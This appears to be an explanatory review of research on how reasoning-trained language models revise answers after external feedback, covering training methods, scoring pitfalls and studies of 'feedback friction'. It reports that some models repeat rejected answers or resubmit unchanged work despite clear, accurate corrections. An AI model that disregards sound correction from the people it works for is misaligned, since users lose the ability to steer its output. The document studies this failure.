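# How reasoning-trained language models respond to corrective feedback

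## What reasoning training is and how a correction reaches a model

A large language model is a program that continues a text one word fragment (a token) at a time. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long piece of working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which does the same, and published an account of how to build such a model. Older models also write a chain of thought, but a far shorter one. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a set of competition problems from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens per problem and solved 24.7%, while R1 wrote 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%. "Reasoning-trained model" covers o1, R1 and the smaller models that learn by imitating them. An "ordinary model" is one that learned to follow instructions without reasoning training.

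After a user objects, a test fails or a second program reviews its work, a model often has to answer again with that feedback included in its input. Reasoning training could make a model better at using the feedback or more likely to keep its first answer, and the way the training works gives reasons to expect either.

### Rewarding the right final answer

OpenAI has disclosed little about o1. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) noted in *Alice in Wonderland* that outsiders did not even know which stage of o1's training used reinforcement learning. Most of what the public knows about the method therefore comes from R1.

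DeepSeek started from a base model trained only to continue web pages and e-books. It gave that model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a single numerical result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A simple rule rewarded attempts whose final answer matched the known one and gave another reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

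The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. An attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. For example, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right and we count only the reward for correctness (1 or 0), the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every token in the right attempts somewhat more likely and every token in the wrong ones somewhat less likely. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

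During this training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought also grew longer, and it began to check its steps, try other approaches and write "wait" before going back over something, though nobody had shown it how. The reward helps explain this change, because an attempt that makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer gets the same reward as one without mistakes.

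R1-Zero, the model from this first stage, produced text that mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek added example conversations, further reinforcement learning and about 800,000 supervised samples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning samples, which DeepSeek made by having an intermediate model answer each prompt several times and keeping only the correct responses.

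The same 800,000 samples were also used for distillation, which trains a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's output. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes this as transferring R1's outputs into standard models instead of using reinforcement learning on the small models themselves. Distillation also worked better: a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning. Distilled models therefore count as reasoning-trained even though they did not go through reinforcement learning themselves, and a finding about them may not hold for models that did, or vice versa.

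### One prompt, one answer

Reasoning training usually gives the model one prompt, takes one response, and bases the reward on that pair alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this single-turn reinforcement learning in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, and point out that most mathematics and coding datasets also contain only a question and an answer for each problem, with no second message. Multi-turn reinforcement learning rewards the outcome of several attempts with feedback between them, but it needs data or an environment that can supply the feedback.

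R1's supervised samples follow the single-turn pattern closely. They average 1.0 rounds of conversation, with 1.1 for code, and Guo and colleagues concede that this may limit the model in longer exchanges. R1 did get a great deal of practice at something that resembles taking a correction, since its chains are full of second thoughts. But there the objection comes from the model's own text, before any answer is final. An objection from someone else, after the answer, need not appear in training at all. (The data did include debugging tasks, so R1 was probably not wholly without practice at repairing finished work.)

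### The path of a correction

In one puzzle that Nezhurina and colleagues use, Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, and the question is how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister. Suppose the solver, the model that answers, overlooks Alice in its chain of thought and answers six. A critic, which may be a person, a model or a program, reads the answer and comments that someone is missing from the count.

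Software then assembles a new prompt. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that contains the original question, followed by every earlier answer and the comment on it. The solver reads this as new input, writes a new chain of thought and gives a second answer. If that answer is also wrong, the software adds it to the prompt with a second comment, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds. The model's parameters stay the same throughout, so the correction exists only as text and has an effect only if it changes what the model writes next.

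Three things have to happen for the correction to succeed:

- The critic has to point out the error correctly. This can fail even under good conditions: Jiang and colleagues gave their critic the right answer and still found some comments that were ambiguous or mistaken.
- The solver's answer has to change because of the comment, which is called uptake. A solver that replies "six" again shows none.
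- The change has to turn the wrong answer into the right one, which is called repair. A solver that moves from six to eight shows uptake without repair.

An accuracy score records the same failure in all three cases, though the remedies would be quite different.

### What the critic can tell the solver

External feedback is any information about an answer that comes from outside the solver. It runs from almost nothing to nearly the whole solution.

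| Kind of feedback | Example | What the solver still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Request for another attempt | "Try again." | Whether there is an error, where it is and what it is |
| Verdict | "The answer is wrong." | Where the error is and what it is |
| Tool result | The third test failed; the program returned 6 | The cause of the failure |
| Location | "The mistake is in step 2." | What is wrong with that step |
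| Written critique | "Alice is also her brother's sister, and you left her out." | The corrected answer |

This order is approximate. A detailed error message can be more useful than a vague critique, and "try again" amounts to a verdict that the answer is wrong when it only follows wrong answers, as in Liu and colleagues' training set-up. Guided refinement is revision after feedback that identifies what is missing or wrong.

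In self-refinement, a model reviews its own answer and tries to improve it without external feedback. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the main weakness of this method as circularity. A critic that shares the solver's blind spots will miss the same errors, and review cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. Test results and search results add outside information, although a solver can still misread them and attribute the error to the wrong part of its work.

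The source of the information in a comment matters, not who writes it. Jiang and colleagues tested three levels of feedback: a bare verdict, a critique by the solver itself, and a critique by a separate model, GPT-4.1 mini. The solver's critique differs from self-refinement because the solver wrote it with access to the correct answer, along with a worked solution where one existed. A filter masked the final answer wherever it appeared in a comment so that the solver could not copy it.

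### Keeping score over several rounds

Most tests with repeated feedback report cumulative accuracy, the share of all problems the solver has got right by a given round. Say a solver gets 60 of 100 problems right on its first attempt. The critic comments on the other 40, and the solver corrects 12, 6 and 2 of them over the next three rounds. Cumulative accuracy starts at 60% and rises to 72%, 78% and then 80%.

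Gap closed is the share of the initially failed problems that the solver has solved by the last round. It equals final accuracy minus initial accuracy, divided by 100 minus initial accuracy. Here it is (80 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 50%. This measure lets us compare this solver with one that starts at 90% and so cannot gain 20 points. The comparison is not quite fair, since the ten problems the better solver initially fails are probably the hardest.

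Cumulative accuracy cannot fall, because only failed problems go back to the solver and correct answers stay counted. A rising curve is therefore partly a result of the scoring method, and a solver that would abandon every correct answer when first challenged would score no worse.

Another attempt also raises the score by luck. If a solver has a 10% chance of solving each remaining problem whenever it tries again, three more rounds will close 27% of the gap (1 − 0.9³) even if it ignores every comment. Guo and colleagues report that R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems in a single attempt on average, but 90.0% of them in at least one of 64 independent attempts. By the formula, that closes about half the gap without any feedback, though with far more attempts than any critic would review. On multiple-choice questions, even a bare verdict helps by elimination, because three rejections out of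 four options leave only one.

A good test therefore needs a comparison in which the solver tries again without the feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) includes one. A large and a small model each revised flawed responses twice, once with a user's comment in the prompt and once without. On 1,000 naturalistic cases, the large model resolved the issue 70% of the time without the comment and 89% with it, while the small model did so 26% and 53% of the time. The comments clearly helped both models, but most of the large model's successes did not depend on them.

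### History: self-correction in 2023 and 2024

Before reasoning-trained models arrived, researchers mainly asked whether a model could correct itself unaided. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and answer again. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on grade-school arithmetic problems and from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice questions about common sense. GPT-4's accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 95.5% to 89.0%. GPT-3.5 mostly kept its answers to the arithmetic problems, but when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

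When the experimenters used the correct answers to decide which problems needed another round, the same GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% and 89.7%. These gains are weaker evidence for external feedback than they appear, because the procedure stops revising a problem once the model answers it correctly. Part of the gain comes from keeping the model from changing right answers, and part comes from giving it extra guesses on the problems it got wrong. Huang and colleagues treat the figures only as an indication of what a model could do with an all-knowing helper.

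Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors separately from fixing them, and found that the ordinary models of that time struggled mainly to find them. They collected 2,186 chains of thought on five tasks, such as sorting words or tracking shuffled objects, and labelled the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the mistake or recognised that there was none only 52.87% of the time. When the researchers supplied the location of the mistake, performance improved on all five tasks.

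Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in their survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. They did find good results where reliable external feedback was available, and also after large-scale training for self-correction.

Two results from 2024 pointed to problems with the solver as well. When Nezhurina and colleagues urged models to reconsider their wrong answers to the Alice puzzle, the models eagerly agreed to look for mistakes but in most attempts failed to find the mistake or revise the answer. *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) studied the removal of bias and toxic language and found that models tended to follow their own chain of thought even where the external feedback was more helpful. This is only weak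 evidence, because the tasks were moral rather than mathematical, but it suggests that a model's own reasoning can compete with a critic's feedback for influence over the answer.

### Two expectations

There is reason to hope that reasoning training may improve revision. R1 learned to check its steps and abandon bad approaches because doing so earned rewards, and it might do the same when a critic comments. Stronger reasoning should also help a solver use a comment to fix its answer. Nezhurina and colleagues found that o1-preview almost always solved a harder puzzle about Alice's cousins, which GPT-4o got right less than one time in five, but they tested only first answers, with no critic involved.

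The other expectation is that reasoning training makes a model less likely to change its first answer. Training rewards a single finished answer, and the data contain few examples of outside feedback changing one. A long chain of thought may also lead the model back to the same answer. Liu and colleagues report that models trained with single-turn reinforcement learning often repeat the same wrong answer, and Jiang and colleagues coined the term "feedback friction" for models' failure to improve as much as good feedback should allow.

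The two expectations differ most clearly on when the solver will act on a correction. If the rechecking it learned in training carries over to outside comments, a reasoning-trained solver should change its answer when the critic is right and keep it when the critic is wrong. If training has only made the solver stick to its answer, it should repeat that answer whether or not the critic is right.

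## Accuracy levels off under repeated near-perfect feedback

In their June 2025 study of feedback friction, Jiang and colleagues tested how well a solver uses corrections by giving it very good ones for up to ten rounds and seeing where its score stopped rising. Their strongest critic, GPT-4.1 mini, knew the correct answer and saw every earlier attempt and comment, so it could address errors that persisted.

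### Nine tasks and five solvers

All nine tasks have definite right answers. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 contain competition mathematics problems, and TriviaQA and PopQA contain factual questions. MMLU and MMLU Pro are multiple-choice exams across many academic subjects, while GPQA is a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science. Jiang and colleagues created the other two tasks, one on multiplying five-digit numbers and one on similar multiplications with the digits read in base 16, where habits from ordinary arithmetic lead to wrong answers. To save time, they ran only a tenth of the questions in MMLU, MMLU Pro, TriviaQA and PopQA.

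The critic received full solutions for AIME, MATH-500, GPQA and the multiplication tasks, but only the final answers for the other four tasks. The filter that hid the answer also varied by task. For ordinary multiplication, it hid the partial products too, since a solver that could read them would only have to add them up. For base-16 multiplication, it hid the final sum but left the partial products visible.

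The five solvers were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested once with "extended thinking" off and once with it on. Only Claude with extended thinking on writes a long chain of thought before it answers, so the study is mostly about models that do not reason at length. All five date from late 2024 or early 2025.

Scores typically rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly. On AIME, Claude with extended thinking started at about 50%, while the others started at 20 to 35%, but its score also leveled off. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were 15 to 25% short of target accuracy, the score they would reach if they used all the correct feedback. On GPQA they were 3 to 8% short. Both Claude solvers scored nearly perfectly on ordinary multiplication, but no solver passed 20% on base-16 multiplication.

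Better feedback improved accuracy. Jiang and colleagues compared feedback of different quality only on the Llama models, because Claude was expensive to run. With GPT-4.1 mini's critiques, Maverick ended at 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. It solved 22 problems instead of 14. Scout gained 33.3 points and Llama 3.3 gained 26.7. On GPQA, the gains were 10.6 points for Maverick, 13.1 for Scout and 6.6 for Llama 3.3. These models therefore used much of what the critic wrote, and "friction" describes their failure to use the rest.

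### How far away is the target?

The size of that remainder depends on the target, which Jiang and colleagues define as the accuracy of an ideal model that incorporates all the feedback. It is unclear how they calculated the target, because the error analysis they refer to for details contains no formula.

The most likely way to calculate the target accuracy is to count the problems the solver got right plus the unsolved ones where the critic's comments were sound. Suppose a solver has 80 of 100 problems right after the last round. If 14 of the remaining 20 had sound comments, and the other 6 had bad comments or flawed questions, the target is 94% and the solver is 14 points short. This reading is consistent with a footnote stating that imperfect feedback lowers the ceiling on the base-16 task.

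If that is the method, the target depends on how someone labels the failures. Each failure labeled as the solver's fault raises the target and widens the gap. Jiang and colleagues publish labels for only two of the five solvers and four of the nine tasks, so it is hard to tell where the other targets came from.

o4-mini, a reasoning-trained model from OpenAI, labeled the unsolved cases of the two Claude solvers. The label "resistance" means the feedback was clear and accurate but the solver failed to incorporate it. The ranges below cover Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking.

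| Task | What the critic knew | Resistance | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Answer and worked solution | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | Answer and worked solution | 85.7–100% | 0–14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Answer only | 71.7–72.4% | 25.0–28.3% | 0–2.6% |
| MMLU Pro | Answer only | 62.8–64.6% | 28.0–30.8% | 6.4–7.4% |

Poor feedback is most common where the critic had no worked solution. A critic that knows only that the answer is C may make up a reason for it. In one law question on a fire insurance policy, GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly said that the insurer's duty to pay depended on the homeowner's premiums, when the right answer was that the duty was independent. "Near-perfect" accurately describes the feedback on AIME but overstates its quality on MMLU Pro.

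### Is it resistance?

The percentages in the table represent small counts. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a gap of 15 to 25% is about five to seven problems. A score of 80% on 30 problems has a standard error of about 7 points, by the formula Jiang and colleagues use for error bars elsewhere in the paper. The GPQA figures of 85.7% and 14.3% are consistent with six cases and one case out of seven.

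Two human annotators checked o4-mini's labels on a random sample of errors, nominally 50 from each task, and agreed with 96% of the labels. The AIME sample must have been smaller, because the two Claude solvers' initial accuracy implies that they left at most about 40 problems unsolved between them, and probably far fewer.

The meaning of the labels is also unclear. The prompt gave o4-mini six, including one for problems too complicated for the solver, but the results have only three categories, with no explanation of how the six became three. According to a note under the prompt, o4-mini saw the first five rounds of each case, which may be enough to tell that a solver did not follow the comments but not whether it could have.

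The main weakness in the AIME result is that it doesn't show whether the solver fails because its earlier answers get in the way or because it lacks the skill to use the feedback. The filter hides the final answer, so the solver still has to work out the rest of a hard problem after a critique names the faulty step. A solver told that its second case is wrong may still be unable to count the cases correctly. A fairer test would give it the same critique in a fresh prompt, without its earlier answers. Success would mean those answers had been getting in the way, while another failure would mean the problem was a lack of skill.

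The paper's printed example of resistance has a different problem, which is that a solver that knew the subject well might also have kept its answer after the feedback. The question is which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat and cited the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The answer key has another crop, so the critic advised Scout to look for the one that came first, without naming it. Scout chose wheat again, and most histories of the Green Revolution do begin with Borlaug's wheat.

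Multiple-choice questions give better evidence for resistance. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver could reach 100% by the fourth attempt through elimination alone. Yet Maverick, when told only whether each answer was right or wrong, ended at 85.9% after ten rounds. On about one question in seven, it must have kept choosing options it had already been told were wrong. Jiang and colleagues saw this in their logs, where solvers often stayed with one or two options instead of working through the list.

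Claude with extended thinking also failed to solve some GPQA questions after detailed critiques, though perhaps as few as seven. The difficulty of the questions cannot fully explain these failures.

Two further results point the same way. The three Llama models failed on 14 different AIME problems between them, but only 5 of these defeated all three, and on GPQA the overlap was 2 out of 29. Most of the unsolved problems were therefore within reach of some model of the same family and period that had the same kind of help. And when Jiang and colleagues drew 25 answers at a time from the Llama 4 models and threw out the ones already tried, scores rose, though still not to the target. Some of the right answers were evidently available to the solver and it was not choosing them. (The version that Jiang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025 links resistance to the solver's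 confidence, which the June text had ruled out.)

The study therefore supports only the modest claim that solvers from early 2025 sometimes failed to use even the simple feedback that an answer was wrong, and that good comments did not bring them to maximum accuracy. It is still unclear how much of the AIME gap is due to resistance to feedback, and the evidence for reasoning-trained models comes from one solver.

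### The flagships of 2025

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) ran a similar loop on stronger models. The paper is mainly about a training method, but it first measured how Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5 did without it. The tasks were HardMath2 (applied mathematics problems written by students in a graduate class), ARC-AGI (puzzles about coloured grids), programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (a mixed set of reasoning problems). The critic saw privileged information, such as the reference solution or the results of hidden tests, and was told not to reveal the answer. A check using text matching and a second model flagged leaks in 0.3% of cases.

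Scores rose over the rounds on all four tasks but leveled off well below a perfect score. With a critic's help, untrained Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 20.5% on ARC-AGI, 33.3% on Codeforces and 42% on Linguini, a set of language puzzles from BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Larger Gemini models tended to do better than smaller ones. GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout, and it pulled ahead on HardMath2 even though both started with almost the same accuracy, so first-attempt accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a solver will use feedback.

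In one extreme example of this failure, a transcript shows Flash assuming that the solution of a differential equation becomes small at large distances. The critic said that this assumption was probably the mistake, but Flash reasoned that it should keep its answer and repeated the same formula. After another, more detailed comment, it gave the formula a third time without any reasoning.

These results show that accuracy also levels off in models other than the Llama models and Claude 3.7. They provide less evidence about why, because Klissarov and colleagues do not estimate a target or classify the failures. They also chose very hard tasks, so lack of skill must account for part of the shortfall.

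*Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026) tested models on ABAP, the programming language of SAP's business software, and gave them the compiler's messages for up to five rounds. GPT-5 solved 19.28% of tasks at first and 52.78% after two rounds of feedback. Most of its gains came in those two rounds, but the models' success rates had not fully leveled off by the last round, and more rounds might have raised them further.

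### When right answers can also change

In the tests so far, the exchange stops once the solver answers a problem correctly, so a correct answer is never revised. In ordinary use, nobody can tell the software when to stop. Chen (2026), in *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used critics that did not see the correct answer. A critic read the solver's work, marked each step as correct, partly correct or wrong, and ended the exchange if it found nothing to fix. Accuracy could fall as well as rise, because a critic could find fault with a correct answer and lead the solver to change it.

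Chen lists results for eleven combinations of benchmark, critic and solver, with limits of one, two, three and four rounds. In nine of them, accuracy dropped at least once as the limit increased. GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort, with the same model at high effort as its critic, scored 87.9%, 94.4%, 93.9% and 94.9% on GPQA as the limit rose from one round to four. Nemotron-3-Super, an open model from Nvidia, rose from 63.3% to 80.0% on the 2025 AIME problems, then fell to 70.0%. Chen blames critics that object to correct steps, errors that accumulate as the solver rewrites its work, and comments that become uninformative once the work is nearly right.

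"Nine of eleven" sounds worse than it is, because each figure comes from a single run and some of the drops are very small. GPT-5.4's drop is one question out of 198, and the only drop in two other combinations is a single question. The list leaves out GPT-5.4 Mini on programming problems, where accuracy rose with every extra round, from 38.5% to 50.0%. The larger drops are harder to dismiss. For example, Nemotron solved three fewer AIME problems with three rounds than with two.

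The study's largest gain also calls for caution. GPT-5.4 Nano scored 26.7% on AIME alone and 90.0% after three rounds of critique. But when Chen drew five answers from Nano without a critic and took the most common one, the score was 88.9%. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore available without feedback, and such a large gain from voting alone suggests that 26.7% understates Nano's ability. Some of the losses look equally odd. Nemotron scored 78.9% on the programming problems alone and 11.0% after one round of critique. Bad advice can't easily explain a drop that large, and a difference in set-up seems more likely.

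*SEPAL* (2026), a study of teams of models that revise under a critic, measures corrected and spoiled answers separately. The first exchange raised average accuracy from 72.59% to 75.91%, which was 89.2% of the total improvement over four exchanges. In that first exchange, 6.50% of answers went from wrong to right and 3.19% went from right to wrong. By the fourth exchange, these figures had risen to 7.79% and 4.07%. The later exchanges still corrected some answers, but they spoiled others almost as fast. On one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy would have been higher if the team had stopped after the first exchange.

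A score can level off because the solver stops correcting its mistakes, as in Jiang and colleagues' loop. Without an answer key, the solver may keep correcting mistakes but make new ones that cancel out the gains, and a critic that pushes harder for changes would make that worse.

### A single revision with a user's comment

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* allows only one revision, so it cannot show where accuracy levels off, but it does show how much of the gain from a first revision comes from the comment itself. Its two solvers were Gemini 3 Flash, which is one generation newer than the Gemini models Klissarov and colleagues tested, and the smaller open model Qwen3-8B.

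Besides the real user comments, the study used 2,000 artificial cases. In each, another model planted an error in a good answer by OpenAI's o3 by swapping a cause and its effect, removing a vital detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a condition. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of these errors without any comment and 95.6% with a comment that explained the fix. Qwen3-8B went from 42.7% to 77.9%. In a smaller comparison, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 92.8% when the comment only identified the error and 89.7% when it said only that there was an error.

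That is close to full use of the feedback in one round. However, the solver was repairing an error planted in an answer it had not written. The mistake did not come from its own reasoning, and friction may occur only when it does. The results on real comments come from natural conversations, but on those the automatic judge of whether an issue was resolved agreed only weakly with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On the planted errors, agreement was good, at 0.81.

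### Models of early and mid-2026

The most useful test of more recent solvers is in *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which compares five attempts with feedback after each failure to five independent attempts with no feedback. The solvers included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 Pro, all at least one generation behind the models of late 2026.

On AdvancedIF, a test of following complicated instructions, the solvers saw the verdict on every requirement, and their accuracy did not level off well below 100%. Four of the seven solvers, including Opus 4.7, solved all 30 tasks within five attempts, and the worst, GPT-5.2, solved 93.3%. With independent attempts, Opus 4.7 had solved only 63.3%.

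Results on a harder benchmark were quite different. In its tasks, the solver has to apply specialist rules from a long prompt and passes only if it meets every item of a grading rubric. The critics could see the rubric. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 wrote their own critiques, and GPT-5.2 wrote those for the other solvers, so the rows below do not rank the models fairly. The columns give the percentage of 30 tasks solved by each attempt.

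| Solver | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Gap closed | Five tries without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 26.7 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 50% | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 36% | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 3.3 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 34% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28% | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 24% | 3.3 |

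On 20 of the tasks, GPT-5.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 0 to 40%. Feedback clearly accounted for most of the improvement, since five attempts without it solved very few tasks. Yet at least half of the tasks remained unsolved after four good critiques. Gemini 3 Flash made most of its gain on the first retry, while Opus 4.7 made its largest single gain on the fourth attempt, so five attempts may be too few to show where Opus 4.7 levels off.

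Across 26 pairs of model and benchmark, Yen and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.08) between a solver's gains from independent retries and its gains from feedback. The uncertainty is wide, but using feedback seems to be a separate skill.

The content of the comments mattered even more than in the Llama experiments. On the rubric tasks, solvers fixed 73.8% of the requirements they had failed at first when the critic knew the rubric, 36.8% when it didn't, and 34.4% when they were told only "failed". The last two results were about the same as starting over with no feedback (36.5%). In programming, a bare "failed" helped more, at least for a strong solver. On one set of coding problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 63.7% in five independent tries, 80.7% when told only that its code had failed, and 98.5% when it saw the failed tests.

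Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 failed revisions with the comments that prompted them. It classified 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% as addressing some, and 22% as addressing none. A second model agreed on 80% of the cases it checked. Three of the solvers were Claude models, like the grader. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro was playing a women's strength coach who had to turn down a male user and give his gender as the reason. It turned him down five times in different words, but the reason it gave each time was that he played on a men's netball team.

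Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its code unchanged in 48% of its coding revisions, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

Other revisions addressed every comment but still failed because they broke something that had been right. GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast against 18 requirements. It missed numbers 4, 8, 11 and 16 at first, then 8, 11 and 16, then 4 and 16, then only 4. On its last attempt, it fixed number 4 but missed number 11 again. All five attempts count as failures in an accuracy score, although the model was acting on most of the feedback.

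### Exact feedback on easy requirements

When the answer is hidden, a model that lacks skill can look like one that resists feedback. One remedy is to use tasks in which the feedback says exactly what to change. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 19 models in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. (This is not the Jiang of the friction study.) The models wrote short texts under rules that a program can check. Some texts needed an exact number of words and certain fixed phrases, some needed particular words in particular places, and some needed a set number of sentences along with a ban on certain words or limits on sentence length. After each draft, the program listed every remaining violation, with details such as how many words to add or cut. The models had eight chances to revise each text.

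Averaged over the three kinds of rule, the best models of mid-2026 were almost perfectly accurate by the end, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 99.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 92.8%. GLM-5.2 (75.7%), DeepSeek V4 Flash (74.0%) and Qwen3.7 Plus (69.0%) all finished below Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that reached 75.8%.

The point at which scores leveled off depended on the rule. On the word-placement tasks, most of the improvement came early, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, for instance, ended at 54.8%. On the exact-length tasks, several models were still improving near the eighth revision, so their final scores are not the highest they could reach.

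Jiang, Liu and colleagues also tested older open models on the length tasks and found that some revise worse than others even when they start from the same drafts. Given identical drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B brought 84.6% of them to the exact length, while Qwen3 14B did so for 15.8%. Another Qwen model typically left the length unchanged when asked for anything from ten words fewer to twenty words more.

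Even this test does not isolate willingness to change, because it also requires counting words, which language models are not naturally good at. Still, vague or wrong comments cannot explain failures on it. The strongest models of mid-2026 no longer show this friction on tasks of this kind. None of the tasks required a solver to give up a conclusion it had reached by reasoning.

### Models of autumn 2026

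The newest solvers appear in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), a study of open-ended work. At the end of September 2026, Alexander asked seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to find a dataset, analyse it and write a short paper, with two chances to revise. Each model also critiqued its own work and the others'. The critic had a 26-item rubric and a report on whether the code ran, but the task has no correct answer to check against. This feedback is therefore well short of near-perfect.

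The average mark rose from 59% to 76% across 147 runs. As in 2025, the gains came early, with 13 points from the first revision and 5 from the second. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest Claude model in the test, gained 46 points, while Opus 5.5, which had much less room to improve, gained 3. The solvers changed the relevant file for 76% of the 3,564 rubric items that had lost marks, which shows at most that they acted on the comments, not that they fixed the problems.

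Alexander then repeated the revisions with the same time and tools but no feedback. Excluding Haiku 4.5, the solvers averaged 74% without feedback and 78% with it. Most of the apparent response to criticism therefore came from having another attempt. One critic's marks for the same paper also varied by almost 4 points between readings, about as much as the difference between the two averages.

Feedback brought no advantage on the most basic measure, whether the project ran at all. With feedback, 79% of final versions ran, compared with 80% without it. Over the two rounds of criticism, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved from 11 to 20 working projects out of 21, while Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 17 to 12. Alexander left out the top models of that generation (Anthropic's Fable, OpenAI's Astra and Google's Argon) because they cost too much to run.

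## Reasoning models and ordinary models given the same feedback

The solvers compared so far differ in size, maker and release date as well as in training, so we cannot tell from their results whether reasoning training itself changes how a model uses corrections. A clean test would give reasoning training to one of two copies of the same base model, then send both the same feedback. Published comparisons approximate this test to varying degrees, and the two that cover several pairs of models have conflicting results. The ordinary model did better in three of four pairs when the feedback was a list of unmet requirements, but the reasoning-trained model did better in both pairs when the feedback was a failed test on a hard programming problem.

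The studies disagree partly because each set-up put the type of model that did worse at a disadvantage. The rest of the disagreement probably depends on how much the feedback left the model to work out for itself.

### A benchmark built on checklists

In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems. They took essay questions from South Korean universities, law questions from the California bar exam, mathematics and statistics problems from Stanford University, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Just under half of the problems are in mathematics or statistics.

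Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. For most problems, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted the checklist from a reference answer, and the researchers edited it. Six experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the questions and judged 96.1% of them appropriate.

A solver has five turns, one for its first answer and four for revisions. After each turn, GPT-4.1 answers every question on the checklist about the response. The main score counts a response only if it meets every item, so one that meets nine out of ten scores the same as one that meets none.

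Lee and colleagues used three main conditions. In self-refinement, the prompt tells the solver to keep improving its response, or to stop if it finds nothing left to improve. In guided refinement, the solver receives every checklist item it missed, reworded from a question ("Does the response...?") into an instruction ("The response should..."). In the half-guided condition, only half of the checklist is available as feedback, and the solver has to discover the other half itself.

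Without guidance, the scores barely changed over the five turns. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 20.8%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 8.1% to 7.9%. With guidance, Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% and R1 91.4%, closing 98% and 91% of the gap to a perfect score. The strict scoring makes these gains look larger than they are, because Opus 4.1's first answers already met 64.5% of the items on average.

In the half-guided condition, solvers handled the items they were given well but did poorly on the rest. So they mostly had trouble finding what was missing, as the ordinary models of 2023 had.

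### Small differences without guidance

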